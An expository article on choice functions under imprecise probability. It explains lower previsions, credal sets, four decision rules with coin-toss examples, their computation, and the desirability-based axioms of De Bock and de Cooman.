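# Choice functions generated by families of lower previsions, and whether a decision rule may leave the choice open

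## Gambles, cautious expectations and set-valued choice

In decision theory, a choice function takes any finite set of options and returns those the decision-maker has not ruled out. The most familiar example is maximising expected utility, which needs a single probability for every uncertain event and returns the best option, or several if they tie. Beliefs are often too vague to support such precise probabilities. For example, someone who has just picked up a bent coin has no grounds for putting the probability of heads at 0.45 rather than 0.46.

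Models of imprecise probability use a set of probabilities, or a cautious expectation called a lower prevision, instead of a single probability. Decision rules for these models may return several options that the agent neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Mathematicians have asked which choice functions come from such models and have found axioms that characterize them. Philosophers have asked whether a rational agent may leave several options open, and what is lost by requiring a single answer. Both groups use the same few definitions.

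### Gambles and a single probability

The states are the ways the world could turn out, and exactly one of them is the true one. For a coin toss, the states are heads and tails. A gamble gives a payoff for each state, with some fixed limit on how large the gains and losses can be. A gamble on a coin can be written as a pair with the payoff for heads first, so (10, -5) pays 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails, while (3, 3) pays 3 for certain.

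Payoffs are in units of utility, not money, and each further unit has the same value as the last. Gambles can therefore be meaningfully added together and scaled up, since two copies of a gamble are exactly twice as good or bad as one. A person can refuse to stake a house at favourable odds without breaking this convention, because the payoff already includes the misery of losing the house. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, lists this assumption among the weak points of the approach because it does not always apply.

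Let p be the probability of heads. The expectation of (10, -5) is 10p - 5(1 - p), or 15p - 5. A linear prevision is the operation that assigns every gamble its expectation under one fixed probability. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, defines it without mentioning probability, as a function P from gambles to real numbers that meets three conditions: P(u) is at least the infimum of u's payoffs (the smallest payoff, if there is one), P(λu) = λP(u) for every real number λ, and P(u + v) = P(u) + P(v). Using previsions instead of probabilities loses no information, because P applied to the gamble (1, 0) equals p.

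The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who introduced the term "prevision", thought of it as a fair price. If p is 0.5, the fair price of (10, -5) is 2.5. An agent who buys the gamble for less or sells it for more gains on average.

The agent then chooses the option with the highest expectation. Take the options (10, -5), (1, 1) and (0, 0), where (0, 0) is the status quo. At p = 0.5 their expectations are 2.5, 1 and 0, so the agent chooses (10, -5). At p = 0.3 the expectation of (10, -5) drops to -0.5, so the agent chooses (1, 1). At p = 0.4 the options (10, -5) and (1, 1) both have expectation 1, and the rule returns both.

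### Why use a set of probabilities

A credal set is a set of probabilities that represents indeterminate beliefs, for example every p from 0.3 to 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the whole committee represents one agent's beliefs.

Scarce evidence is one reason to use a credal set. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and another has never been tossed. A precise agent will probably assign 0.5 to heads for both, based on observation for the first and symmetry for the second. The philosopher James Joyce holds that this hides a real difference, because the evidence is equally balanced in the two cases but has much more weight in the first. Credal sets can represent the difference, with {0.5} for the familiar coin and everything from 0 to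 1 for the unknown one. Defenders of single probabilities reply that their model represents it too, because one new toss should shift the agent's opinion of the unknown coin far more than that of the familiar one. This is a fair reply about learning, but it doesn't help with choice. The same bet still has the same expectation on either coin now, so the model doesn't support an agent who would rather bet on the familiar one.

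Evidence may also be plentiful but conflicting, as when two equally reliable witnesses report opposite biases or two experts disagree. Averaging the experts' probabilities can produce an opinion that neither holds. Suppose both regard events X and Y as independent, but one gives each event probability 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average gives each event probability 1/2, so independence would require a joint probability of 1/4, but the average of the experts' joint probabilities (1/9 and 4/9) is 5/18. Averaging therefore introduces a correlation that neither expert believes in, whereas a set containing just the two opinions does not.

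De Vos, de Cooman and colleagues (2025), in *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics*, compare a single probability to a complete theory in logic, one that settles every yes-or-no question. Logicians readily reason from incomplete theories, and De Vos and colleagues see no more reason to insist on completeness when dealing with uncertainty than in logic.

The set can be interpreted in two ways. One probability in it may be correct, but the agent does not know which. Or, as the philosopher Isaac Levi held, the agent's belief may itself be indeterminate, so that no single probability in the set is the correct one. The mathematics below is the same either way, but the case for leaving a choice open is stronger on Levi's view.

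### Lower and upper previsions

Let the credal set contain every p from 0.3 to 0.6. The expectation of (10, -5) is 15p - 5, which rises from -0.5 at p = 0.3 to 4 at p = 0.6. The smallest value, -0.5, is the gamble's lower prevision, and the largest, 4, is its upper prevision. The opposite gamble, (-10, 5), has expectation 5 - 15p, whose smallest value is -4, which is minus the upper prevision of (10, -5). In general, the upper prevision of u is minus the lower prevision of -u, so a theory of lower previsions also covers upper previsions.

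De Bock's definition of a coherent lower prevision again leaves probabilities out. It is a function L from gambles to real numbers such that, for all gambles u and v:

- L(u) is at least the infimum of u;
- L(λu) = λL(u) for every λ greater than 0 (positive homogeneity);
- L(u + v) is at least L(u) + L(v) (superadditivity).

The conditions are those for a linear prevision, with two weakened. Scaling works only for positive factors, because a negative factor turns the worst case into the best case. Because the evaluation is cautious, the value of a sum may exceed the sum of the values. With p between 0.3 and 0.6, L(10, -5) is -0.5, reached at p = 0.3. For the mirror-image gamble (-5, 10), the expectation is 10 - 15p and the lower prevision is 1, reached at p = 0.6. These lower previsions add up to 0.5, but the two gambles together give (5, 5), a certain gain of 5. No single probability is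 the worst one for both gambles, so each hedges the other.

The lower prevision L(u) can also be read as the agent's highest buying price for u. The agent commits to buying u at any price below L(u), but not necessarily at L(u) itself. For (10, -5) this price is -0.5, so the agent will definitely take the gamble only if somebody adds more than 0.5 to it. The upper prevision is the lowest price at which the agent commits to selling, here 4. The agent has made no commitment at prices between the two. Buying at 2, for instance, amounts to accepting (8, -7), whose expectation ranges from -2.5 to 2 across the credal set, and selling at 2 reverses the signs. For a linear prevision, the buying and selling prices coincide in de Finetti's fair price.

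On this reading, the three conditions require prices to be consistent with each other. Miranda gives an example that fails them, in which an agent will pay up to 0.6 for a unit payoff on one of two outcomes and up to 0.6 for a unit payoff on the other. If the outcomes are the two sides of a coin, these are the gambles (1, 0) and (0, 1). Someone can sell the agent both at 0.59 each, collect 1.18, and pay out exactly 1 however the coin lands.

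Prices can also be inconsistent by being too low. Suppose an agent will pay up to 0.3 for (1, 0) but names -2 as the highest price for (10, -5). Fifteen copies of (1, 0) make (15, 0), for which the agent must be willing to pay up to 4.5. Subtracting a certain 5 gives (10, -5), so the agent's commitments already imply a price of at least -0.5. Coherence therefore rules out the price of -2, even though no one can exploit it for a sure profit.

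### The lower envelope theorem

The price of -0.5 follows from consistency alone, yet it equals the smallest expectation computed earlier. The lower envelope theorem explains why. In De Bock's version, taken from the statistician Peter Walley, a function is a coherent lower prevision if and only if there is a nonempty set of linear previsions such that the function gives each gamble the smallest value that any of them assigns to it.

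Half of this is easy to prove. Every linear prevision respects the infimum and positive scaling, so the minimum over a set of them does too. The minimum is superadditive because the linear prevision that gives u + v its lowest value gives u and v at least their own lowest values.

A coherent lower prevision L in turn determines a credal set, which contains every linear prevision P that dominates it, meaning that P(u) is at least L(u) for all gambles u. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) states that when L is coherent, its value for each gamble is the lowest value that these previsions give it. In the coin example, L(10, -5) = -0.5 implies that 15p - 5 is at least -0.5, so p is at least 0.3. L(-10, 5) = -4 implies that p is at most 0.6, so these two prices are enough to recover the whole credal set.

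They would have returned the same set, however, if the original had contained only the two probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. For a coin, an expectation is linear in p, so its smallest value always falls at an end point and the values in between never affect a price. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) shows that, for finitely many states, any non-empty closed set of probabilities yields a lower prevision, but one can recover the set from it only if the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Levi wanted credal sets to be convex because he thought each average was a possible resolution of the conflict, which the agent should not exclude in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* points out the awkward consequence that some of these averages violate independence judgements on which the conflicting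 opinions agree, as with the two experts above. Convexity matters in practice because some decision rules give different answers for {0.3, 0.6} and for the full interval.

The theory uses gambles and not just events because the lowest probabilities of events do not always determine the lower previsions of gambles. For a coin, the lowest probabilities of heads and tails are enough to determine them. With three or more states, the lowest probabilities of events may not be enough. Miranda shows two different sets of probabilities that assign every event the same lowest probability but have different lower previsions for some gambles.

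### Choice functions, ties and indecision

A choice function C assigns to every finite set A of gambles a subset C(A), the choice set, and rejects the other gambles in A. Suppose the probability p of the first state lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the options are (10, -5), the status quo (0, 0) and (-1, -1). Any sensible rule rejects (-1, -1), since the status quo pays more in every state. A rule that leaves the choice open when probabilities in the credal set rank the options differently keeps the other two, because (10, -5) has the higher expectation at p = 0.6 and the status quo has it at p = 0.3. Because a choice function is defined for every finite set of options, it also specifies how the choice set changes when an option is added, removed or altered.

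De Bock distinguishes two interpretations of a choice set that contains several options. Either the agent may choose any of them, or the agent's information does not determine which to choose, and the function only rejects the other options without recommending any one of those left. Jansen and Rodemann (2026), in *Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information*, call these the strong and the weak interpretation. They give the example of a person dressing to go out in uncertain weather. If the person assumes that a benevolent power will arrange the weather, two of the outfits tie because their best cases are the same, and the person is indifferent between them. If the person knows only that sun is at least as likely as cloud, cloud as rain, and rain as lightning, no outfit is rejected, because for any two of them, some probabilities and utilities that fit this information favour one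 and others favour the other.

A small improvement to either option breaks a tie, which distinguishes the two cases. At the single probability p = 0.4, (10, -5) and (1, 1) both have expectation 1. If we add 0.1 to each payoff of (10, -5), it becomes (10.1, -4.9), with expectation 1.1, and the rule rejects (1, 1). If we add 0.1 to each payoff of (1, 1) instead, the rule rejects (10, -5).

Suppose the credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and the choice is between (10, -5) and the status quo. With a bonus of 0.1, the gamble's expectation runs from -0.4 to 4.1, so which option is better still depends on the probability. Adding 0.1 to the status quo instead doesn't settle the choice either. The gamble needs a bonus of more than 0.5 to be better under every probability in the set, and the status quo needs more than 4. These thresholds are the distances from zero to the gamble's lower and upper previsions,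 which therefore measure how much each option can improve before the choice is settled.

The test answers an old behaviourist objection that the agent ends up taking one option or the other, so an observer cannot tell whether the agent was indifferent or undecided. A single choice cannot show this, but a choice function covers both the original pair and the improved pair, so an observer can tell by comparing the two choice sets. Philosophers of value use the same test on goods that seem hard to compare. As Boot sets out the inference, if A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved A is still not better than B, then A and B were not equally good. Philosophers dispute which relation does hold between them. Joseph Raz calls it incomparability, while Ruth Chang argues for a further relation, parity.

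These ideas come from separate literatures. Isaac Levi's *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) was an early statement of the view that a rational agent may hold a set of probabilities. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed lower previsions into a full account of statistical reasoning, extending earlier work by de Finetti, C.A.B. Smith and Peter Williams. *The logic behind desirable sets of things, and its filter representation* (2023) credits Joseph Kadane and colleagues with bringing choice functions into the field. In 2010 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Kadane published axioms for coherent choice functions, which *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) describes as a generalisation of Herman Rubin's 1987 axioms that allows incomparable options. De Bock's paper combines these ideas by letting a set of lower previsions generate one choice function.

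## Four decision rules for a set of probabilities

With a credal set, each gamble has a range of expectations instead of one, and the rule of maximising expected utility can be extended in several ways. Four of them are E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance and Γ-maximin. When the credal set contains only one probability, all four reduce to maximising expected utility. Otherwise they can return different choice sets for the same beliefs and options.

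### The four formulas

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, keeps an option if at least one probability in the credal set gives it the highest expectation on the menu, alone or tied. The choice set is therefore the union of the options that maximise expected utility under each probability, which is how Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) write the rule in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*.

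Maximality, which comes from Peter Walley, rejects an option only if a single rival has a higher expectation under every probability in the set. If the credal set is closed (it contains its own boundary), a rival v beats u in this way exactly when the lower prevision L(v - u) is above zero. If lower previsions are read as buying prices, the agent would then pay a positive price to have v instead of u.

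Interval dominance compares options using only their lowest and highest expectations, and rejects an option whose highest expectation is below some rival's lowest. The name sometimes refers to a much stricter rule, which keeps an option only if its lowest expectation is at least as high as every rival's highest. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, points out that the stricter rule often rejects every option, and it is not used further here.

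Γ-maximin chooses an option with the highest minimum expectation over Γ, the set of probabilities. Troffaes's *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (2007) describes this rule as the best an agent can do in a game against nature, where nature picks the probability in Γ that is worst for the agent.

Let A be the menu, M the credal set and U(u) the upper prevision of u, and let P stand for the linear prevision of a probability in M. An option u in A stays in the choice set if:

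- E-admissibility: for some P in M, for every v in A, P(u) ≥ P(v);
- maximality: for every v in A, for some P in M, P(u) ≥ P(v);
- interval dominance: for every v in A, U(u) ≥ L(v);
- Γ-maximin: for every v in A, L(u) ≥ L(v).

The formulas for E-admissibility and maximality contain the same inequality and differ only in the order of "for some P" and "for every v". E-admissibility requires a single probability P to satisfy the inequality for all of u's rivals, while maximality allows a different P for each rival. With only two options, u has only one rival, so the two rules agree.

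Jansen and Rodemann describe a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. Like maximality, it allows a different probability for each rival, but no two of these probabilities may be more than a fixed distance ε apart. Setting ε to zero gives E-admissibility, and a large enough ε gives maximality.

### A coin of unknown bias

Bradley's example uses a coin about which the agent knows nothing, so p can be anything from 0 to 1. The options are l = (10, -5), m = (-5, 10) and the status quo n = (0, 0). Their expectations are:

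- l: 15p - 5, which runs from -5 to 10;
- m: 10 - 15p, which runs from 10 down to -5;
- n: 0 throughout.

The expectations of l and m, 15p - 5 and 10 - 15p, are equal at p = 0.5, where both are 2.5. The expectation of l exceeds 2.5 when p is above 0.5, and that of m does when p is below 0.5, so the larger of the two is never less than 2.5. Since n is constantly 0, it is never the best of the three, and E-admissibility returns l and m.

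Maximality compares n with one rival at a time. The status quo is at least as good as l whenever p is at most 1/3 and at least as good as m whenever p is at least 2/3, so neither rival beats it under every probability. The status quo does not beat either rival under every probability, since each has a higher expectation than n at one end of the range. Neither l nor m beats the other, since l has the higher expectation when p is above 0.5 and m when p is below 0.5. Maximality therefore returns all three options.

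Interval dominance also returns all three options, because none has an upper prevision below 0, the highest of the lower previsions. Γ-maximin compares the lower previsions, -5, -5 and 0, and returns n alone. On this menu, therefore, the choices of Γ-maximin and E-admissibility have no option in common.

Maximality keeps n only because the credal set contains both a probability of heads of at most 1/3 and one of at least 2/3. Jansen and Rodemann's intermediate rule also takes into account how far apart these probabilities are. The closest such pair, p = 1/3 and p = 2/3, differs by 1/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails, a total of 2/3. If ε measures this total, the intermediate rule rejects n when ε is below 2/3 and keeps it when ε is at least 2/3.

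Suppose now that the agent learns that p lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The expectation of m then runs from 1 to 5.5, so it exceeds n's expectation of 0, and maximality and interval dominance drop n. These two rules and E-admissibility now all return l and m. Troffaes counts it as an advantage of these three rules that shrinking the credal set never adds an option to their choice sets. Γ-maximin lacks this property, and here it switches from n to m, which it rejected before, because the lowest expectations are now -0.5 for l, 1 for m and 0 for n.

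### Inclusions among the rules

Troffaes also compares the rules using six gambles on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Each gamble's lowest and highest expectations occur at these two values.

| Gamble | Expectation at p = 0.28 | Expectation at p = 0.70 | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| (0, 4) | 2.88 | 1.20 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
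| (3, 2) | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| (2.35, 2.35) | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality, interval dominance, Γ-maximin |
| (4.1, -0.3) | 0.93 | 2.78 | interval dominance |
| (0.5, 3) | 2.30 | 1.25 | none |

Here maximality rejects (4.1, -0.3), but interval dominance keeps it. Swapping (4.1, -0.3) for (4, 0) changes the payoffs by (-0.1, 0.3). The expectation of this change is 0.3 - 0.4p, which is at least 0.02 throughout the credal set, so maximality rejects (4.1, -0.3). Interval dominance keeps it because the two gambles' ranges of expectations overlap almost completely. The rule computes each range separately, so it can compare the lowest expectation of one gamble with the highest expectation of the other even when these occur at different values of p.

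The sure payment of 2.35 plays the same role as n in Bradley's example. The gamble (0, 4) has an expectation of at least 2.4 when p is at most 0.4, and (3, 2) does when p is at least 0.4. The sure payment is therefore never the best option, though no single alternative has a higher expectation for every p. Troffaes adds that an agent who takes (0, 4) with probability 0.2 and (3, 2) with probability 0.8 can expect 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than 2.35. If the menu includes all such randomised choices and the credal set is convex, maximality and E-admissibility coincide.

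For closed convex credal sets, Troffaes proves three inclusions that hold on every menu:

- every E-admissible option is maximal;
- every maximal option survives interval dominance;
- every Γ-maximin option is maximal.

For any credal set, every E-admissible option is maximal, and interval dominance permits every maximal option. If one probability favours u against all rivals, then for each rival some probability favours u, so E-admissibility implies maximality. *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice* (Troffaes, 2007) accordingly states this inclusion for sets that need be neither convex nor closed. If interval dominance rejects u because the lowest expectation of v exceeds the highest expectation of u, then v has a higher expectation than u under every probability, so maximality also rejects u.

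The Γ-maximin inclusion needs the set to be closed if maximality rejects any option that a rival beats under every probability. Suppose p can be any number above 0.5 but not 0.5 itself. The gamble (1, -1) has expectation 2p - 1, which is always positive, so it beats the status quo under every probability. But its lower prevision is 0, the same as the status quo's, because 2p - 1 can be arbitrarily close to 0. Γ-maximin therefore keeps the status quo, which maximality rejects. None of the three inclusions requires convexity.

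Convexity affects which options are E-admissible. Suppose the credal set contains only 0.28 and 0.70, not the values between them. In the table, (0, 4) is best at 0.28 and (4, 0) at 0.70, so E-admissibility now rejects (3, 2), which is best only for p between 0.4 and 2/3. Maximality returns the same options as before, because a rival with the higher expectation at both ends also has it in between. *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice* cites a stronger result by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, that when there are finitely many states, any two different sets of probabilities give different E-admissible options on some menu. Observing all of an agent's choices could therefore reveal the agent's exact credal set if the agent uses E-admissibility, but not if the agent uses maximality, because filling in the gaps in the set would not change the choices.

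Troffaes applies all the rules only after discarding any option that pays less than a rival in some state and never pays more. Bradley gives an example in which this matters. One bet pays 1 if the next toss of a coin of unknown bias lands heads, and another pays 1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. The first bet is plainly better, but at p = 0 both have expectation 0 and at p = 1 both have expectation 1. Because of these ties, all four formulas keep the bet on ten heads unless dominated options are discarded first.

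That step no longer helps if the bet on ten heads also pays a sure bonus. However small the bonus is, that bet is then strictly better at p = 0, so E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance keep it, and Γ-maximin chooses it alone. Bradley considers this a defect of maximality that the stricter rules do not fix. Much of the problem comes from the credal set, though. If p is known to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the plain bet on heads is better by almost 0.1 or more before the bonus is added, and every rule except interval dominance rejects the bet on ten heads when the bonus is 0.05.

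### When the menu changes

The economist Amartya Sen formulated two conditions for consistency between choices from different menus. The first, alpha, requires that a chosen option stays chosen when other options are removed. Bradley illustrates a violation with a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and orders steak instead. The second, gamma, requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined. For example, if steak is acceptable both when the alternative is fish and when it is chicken, it should be acceptable when all three are available.

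Both E-admissibility and maximality satisfy alpha. If an option is the best of five at p = 0.7, it is also the best of any three of the five that include it. If no rival on the full menu beats an option under every probability, no rival on a shorter menu drawn from it does either.

Maximality also satisfies gamma. If an option is chosen from each of two menus, no rival on either menu beats it, so no rival on the combined menu does. The same argument covers every rule that rejects an option only when it loses a comparison with a single rival, including interval dominance and Γ-maximin.

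E-admissibility violates gamma, as the coin of unknown bias shows. From l and n it returns both, since l is best when p is at least 1/3 and n when p is at most 1/3. It also returns both from m and n. From all three it returns only l and m, so n is acceptable on each of the smaller menus but not on the combined one. Jansen and Rodemann use a similar example, with (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) and p between 0.3 and 0.8, to prove that no pairwise ranking of options can generate E-admissibility. Since p is restricted in their example, the violation does not require complete ignorance about the coin.

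Bradley treats the violation as a reason to prefer maximality, which rejects fewer options but satisfies gamma. A defender of Levi can reply that the two acceptances of n rest on incompatible opinions. The status quo is as good as l only if heads is unlikely, and as good as m only if heads is likely, and no opinion in the credal set meets both conditions. The dispute is therefore about what makes an option acceptable. If it is enough that no available rival is definitely better, gamma is hard to deny. If the option must be best according to some coherent opinion, gamma has little appeal, because an option can be best on each of two menus under incompatible opinions without being best on their union under any opinion.

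The reply is persuasive when the agent regards the probabilities in the set as rival opinions, one of which should guide the choice. It is weaker for an agent whose only firm commitments are comparisons between pairs of gambles, as in Walley's account of buying and selling. Such an agent would not pay anything to exchange n for l or for m.

### Computing the choice sets

The two ends of a coin's interval are its extreme points, the probabilities that are not averages of others in the set. On any closed convex credal set, the smallest and largest values of an expectation occur at extreme points. If there are finitely many, we can compute a table like the one above, with a row for each option and a column for each extreme point. Three of the rules can then be read directly from the table:

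- Γ-maximin finds the smallest number in each row and keeps the rows where it is largest;
- interval dominance rejects a row whose largest number is below the smallest number in another row;
- maximality rejects a row if another row has a larger number in every column.

In the table of six gambles, (0.5, 3) has the values 2.30 and 1.25, and the sure payment has 2.35 in both columns, so maximality rejects (0.5, 3).

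E-admissibility takes more work to check, because an option may be best only at a probability between the extreme points, as (3, 2) is. Every probability in the set is a weighted average of extreme points, so we look for weights that make the option at least as good as all its rivals. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and each rival adds one linear inequality. This gives one linear program for each option, which standard software solves quickly.

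In Bradley's example, let w be the weight on p = 1 and 1 - w the weight on p = 0. The status quo n is at least as good as l only if 15w - 5 ≤ 0, so w is at most 1/3. It is at least as good as m only if 10 - 15w ≤ 0, so w is at least 2/3. No weight meets both conditions, because adding the two inequalities gives 5 ≤ 0. The status quo is therefore not E-admissible. By linear programming duality, an option fails to be E-admissible exactly when some weighted average of its rivals has a higher expectation under every probability in the set. Here, half of l plus half of m has an expectation of 2.5 under every probability, while n has an expectation of 0.

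Decadt and colleagues give both versions of the program, one that searches for a suitable probability and one that searches for a proof that none exists. They start from an agent's statements about which options to reject from which menus, and these statements can produce a non-convex credal set. Their algorithm divides this set into convex pieces and solves one program per piece until it finds a probability that makes the option best.

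Often the agent supplies only a few bounds on expectations and no list of extreme points, so finding each lower prevision requires solving a linear program. For k options, Troffaes counts 2k programs for interval dominance, k² - k for maximality and k for E-admissibility, though those for E-admissibility each have up to k extra constraints. Because every maximal option survives interval dominance, Troffaes suggested applying interval dominance first, since it takes less computation, to shorten the list of options.

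Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, tested this suggestion along with several algorithms for maximality. The fastest picks any probability from the credal set and sorts the gambles by their expectations under it. The top gamble is E-admissible and therefore maximal. A gamble cannot beat one ranked above it, so the algorithm compares each gamble only with those higher up. This takes k - 1 linear programs if just one gamble is maximal and k(k - 1)/2 if all are. For 256 gambles that is between 255 and 32,640, half as many as an earlier pairwise algorithm needs in the same two cases. The programs can also stop early, because only the sign of L(v - u) matters.

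Nakharutai and colleagues ran the algorithms on random problems with 4 or 64 states and 16, 64 or 256 gambles, repeating each set-up 100 times and varying how many gambles were maximal. The sorting algorithm was the fastest in every set-up. It and the earlier pairwise algorithm were about ten times faster than methods that solve one much larger program per gamble. Applying interval dominance first, a suggested shortcut, sped up the methods with large programs but slowed down both pairwise algorithms. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) extends the work to those three rules. Γ-maximax chooses the option with the highest upper prevision.

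All these methods assume that linear constraints define the credal set. Some judgements of independence lead to non-linear constraints, and the set can then be replaced by a finite sample of probabilities. *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice* gives upper bounds on how many probabilities the sample needs if the probabilities of the states may be off by a total of 0.2. The bound is about 2,000 for 4 states, over 70 million for 8 and about 10^17 for 16. These are worst cases, and a credal set with more structure may need far fewer. For maximality it is enough to approximate the extreme points, whereas for E-admissibility the sample has to cover the whole set.

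## Reading a rejection as a claim that something better is available

The four rules above use a credal set to determine which options to reject. De Bock and Gert de Cooman instead start from the rejections and ask what an agent commits to by making them. They did this for gambles in *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018) and for more general kinds of option in *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability* (2019). On their reading, an agent who rejects u from a menu A holds that A contains some option v that the agent strictly prefers to u.

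An agent can reject an option without knowing which available option is better. In Bradley's example of a coin of unknown bias, the options are l = (10, -5), m = (-5, 10) and the status quo n = (0, 0). E-admissibility rejects n when all three are available, but keeps it when only one of l and m is available with it. On De Bock and de Cooman's reading, this agent holds that l or m is better than n and has no view on which. The position makes sense, because at least one of l and m has a positive expectation whatever the bias is, but a list of preferences between pairs of options cannot express it.

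### From preferences to desirable gambles

De Bock and de Cooman assume that the agent's preference is a strict partial order, meaning that no option is better than itself, and that if w is better than v and v is better than u, then w is better than u. The order may leave many pairs unranked. They also assume that the agent prefers one option to another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some, and that a preference still holds when we add the same gamble to both options or multiply both by the same positive number. These last two assumptions rely on the convention that payoffs are in units of utility. The 2019 paper mentions that we can avoid this convention by replacing payoffs with functions of both the state and the reward, and the theory then holds unchanged.

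Subtracting u from both sides turns a preference for v over u into a preference for v - u over the zero gamble. This means that v - u is desirable, so the agent would rather commit to it than not gamble at all. The agent therefore rejects u from A exactly when the set of differences v - u, with v in A, contains a desirable gamble. Suppose the menu offers l, m and a sure payment of 1. E-admissibility rejects the sure payment, since the better of l and m always has an expectation of at least 2.5. Subtracting (1, 1) from l and m gives (9, -6) and (-6, 9), so rejecting the sure payment amounts to claiming that at least one of these gambles is desirable.

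A desirable gamble set is a finite set of gambles that the agent believes contains at least one desirable gamble. Let K be the collection of the agent's desirable gamble sets. K determines the whole choice function, because C(A) excludes an option u in A exactly when the set of differences v − u, for the other options v in A, is in K.

Two of the four rules do not fit this reading. With p anywhere from 0 to 1, Γ-maximin rejects l in favour of the status quo, which would make -l = (-10, 5) desirable. It also rejects -l in favour of the status quo, which would make l desirable. The agent would then strictly prefer each side of the same bet to not betting, though the two sides together pay nothing. Interval dominance does not fit because its choice can change when we subtract the same gamble from every option. On Troffaes's coin, with p between 0.28 and 0.70, it keeps (4.1, -0.3) when the only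 alternative is (4, 0). Subtracting (4.1, -0.3) from both leaves the zero gamble and (-0.1, 0.3). The expectation of (-0.1, 0.3) is at least 0.02, so interval dominance now rejects the zero gamble, which corresponds to the option it kept before.

A defender of Γ-maximin can reply that a rejection need not express a preference of this kind. A cautious agent may turn l down because it could do badly, and turn -l down for the same reason. This attitude is coherent in the everyday sense, and nothing in De Bock and de Cooman's papers refutes it. Their axioms apply to agents whose rejections express strict preferences that don't depend on what else the agent already holds.

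Three principles of desirability follow from the assumptions about preference:

- the zero gamble is not desirable;
- every positive gamble is desirable, where a positive gamble never loses and gains in at least one state;
- if u and v are desirable, so is λu + μv, for any weights λ and μ that are non-negative and not both zero.

Together these principles rule out more than the zero gamble. If u never gains and sometimes loses, then -u is positive and hence desirable. If u were also desirable, their sum, zero, would be desirable, contradicting the first principle. For the same reason, a gamble and its negation are never both desirable.

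The 2019 paper also allows a narrower version of the second principle, under which only gambles whose gains stay above some fixed positive amount are automatically desirable. The continuity condition for lower previsions uses that version. The examples below use the wider version, under which an agent automatically rejects an option that pays less than a rival in some state and never pays more. Troffaes needed a separate step to discard such options.

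### Five axioms for K

De Bock and de Cooman call K coherent if it satisfies five axioms, and they derive each from the three principles. The numbering here follows the 2019 paper.

Under K0, if A is in K, then A without the zero gamble is also in K. Some gamble in A is desirable, and it is not the zero gamble, so it remains when the zero gamble is removed.

K1 requires that the set {0} is not in K, because its only gamble is not desirable. The 2018 paper instead has the axiom that the empty set is not in K. The two axioms are equivalent, since if {0} were in K, K0 would put the empty set in K, and if the empty set were in K, K4, below, would put {0} in K.

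K2 puts {u} in K for every positive gamble u, which is the second principle again.

K3 extends the third principle to sets. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are in K, and for each pair of gambles u in A₁ and v in A₂ we choose weights λ and μ, non-negative and not both zero, which may differ from pair to pair. Under K3, the set of all the resulting gambles λu + μv is also in K.

A₁ contains at least one desirable gamble, say u*, and A₂ contains at least one, say v*, though the agent may not know which gambles these are. The new set contains a combination for every pair, so it contains the combination of u* and v*, which is desirable by the third principle. The weights can vary from pair to pair because the argument uses only the weights for (u*, v*), and any permitted weights will do.

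Suppose, for example, that the agent holds that a or b is desirable, and also that c or d is. With all weights equal to 1, one of a + c, a + d, b + c and b + d must then be desirable. If c and d instead get zero weight whenever they are paired with a, one of a, b + c and b + d must be desirable. Using the same set twice lets us rescale each gamble by its own factor, so "(10, -5) or (-5, 10)" implies "(2, -1) or (-50, 100)". Pairing a set with a single positive gamble, which is desirable by K2, lets us replace any gamble in the set with a better one.

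Under K4, if A is in K, then so is every finite set that contains A, since the desirable gamble in A is also in the larger set.

K0, K1, K2 and K4 are hard to dispute once we accept this reading of a rejection. Nearly all the inferential power comes from K3, which an agent violates if they would accept one copy of a bet but not ten. K3 therefore reintroduces the assumption about utility that Miranda had doubts about.

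### The same conditions as rules for choosing

Since K and the choice function determine each other, each axiom has a counterpart for choices. De Bock and de Cooman prove that K is coherent exactly when the choice function meets these conditions:

- **Translation invariance:** the agent rejects u from A if and only if the agent rejects u + w from the menu made by adding w to every option in A.
- **No empty choice:** the agent never rejects every option on a non-empty menu.
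- **Respect for sure gains:** the agent rejects the zero gamble when a positive gamble is the alternative.
- **Combination:** if the agent rejects the zero gamble when it is added to A₁ and when it is added to A₂, the agent also rejects it when it is added to any set that K3 forms from the two.
- **Sen's alpha:** if the agent rejects u from a menu, the agent still rejects u when the menu gets longer.

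*Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (Decadt, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) gives a short direct proof of the second condition. If the agent rejected every option, each one would have a better one on the same menu. Because the menu is finite, repeatedly moving to a better option would eventually lead back to an option already visited. By transitivity, that option would be better than itself, which is impossible.

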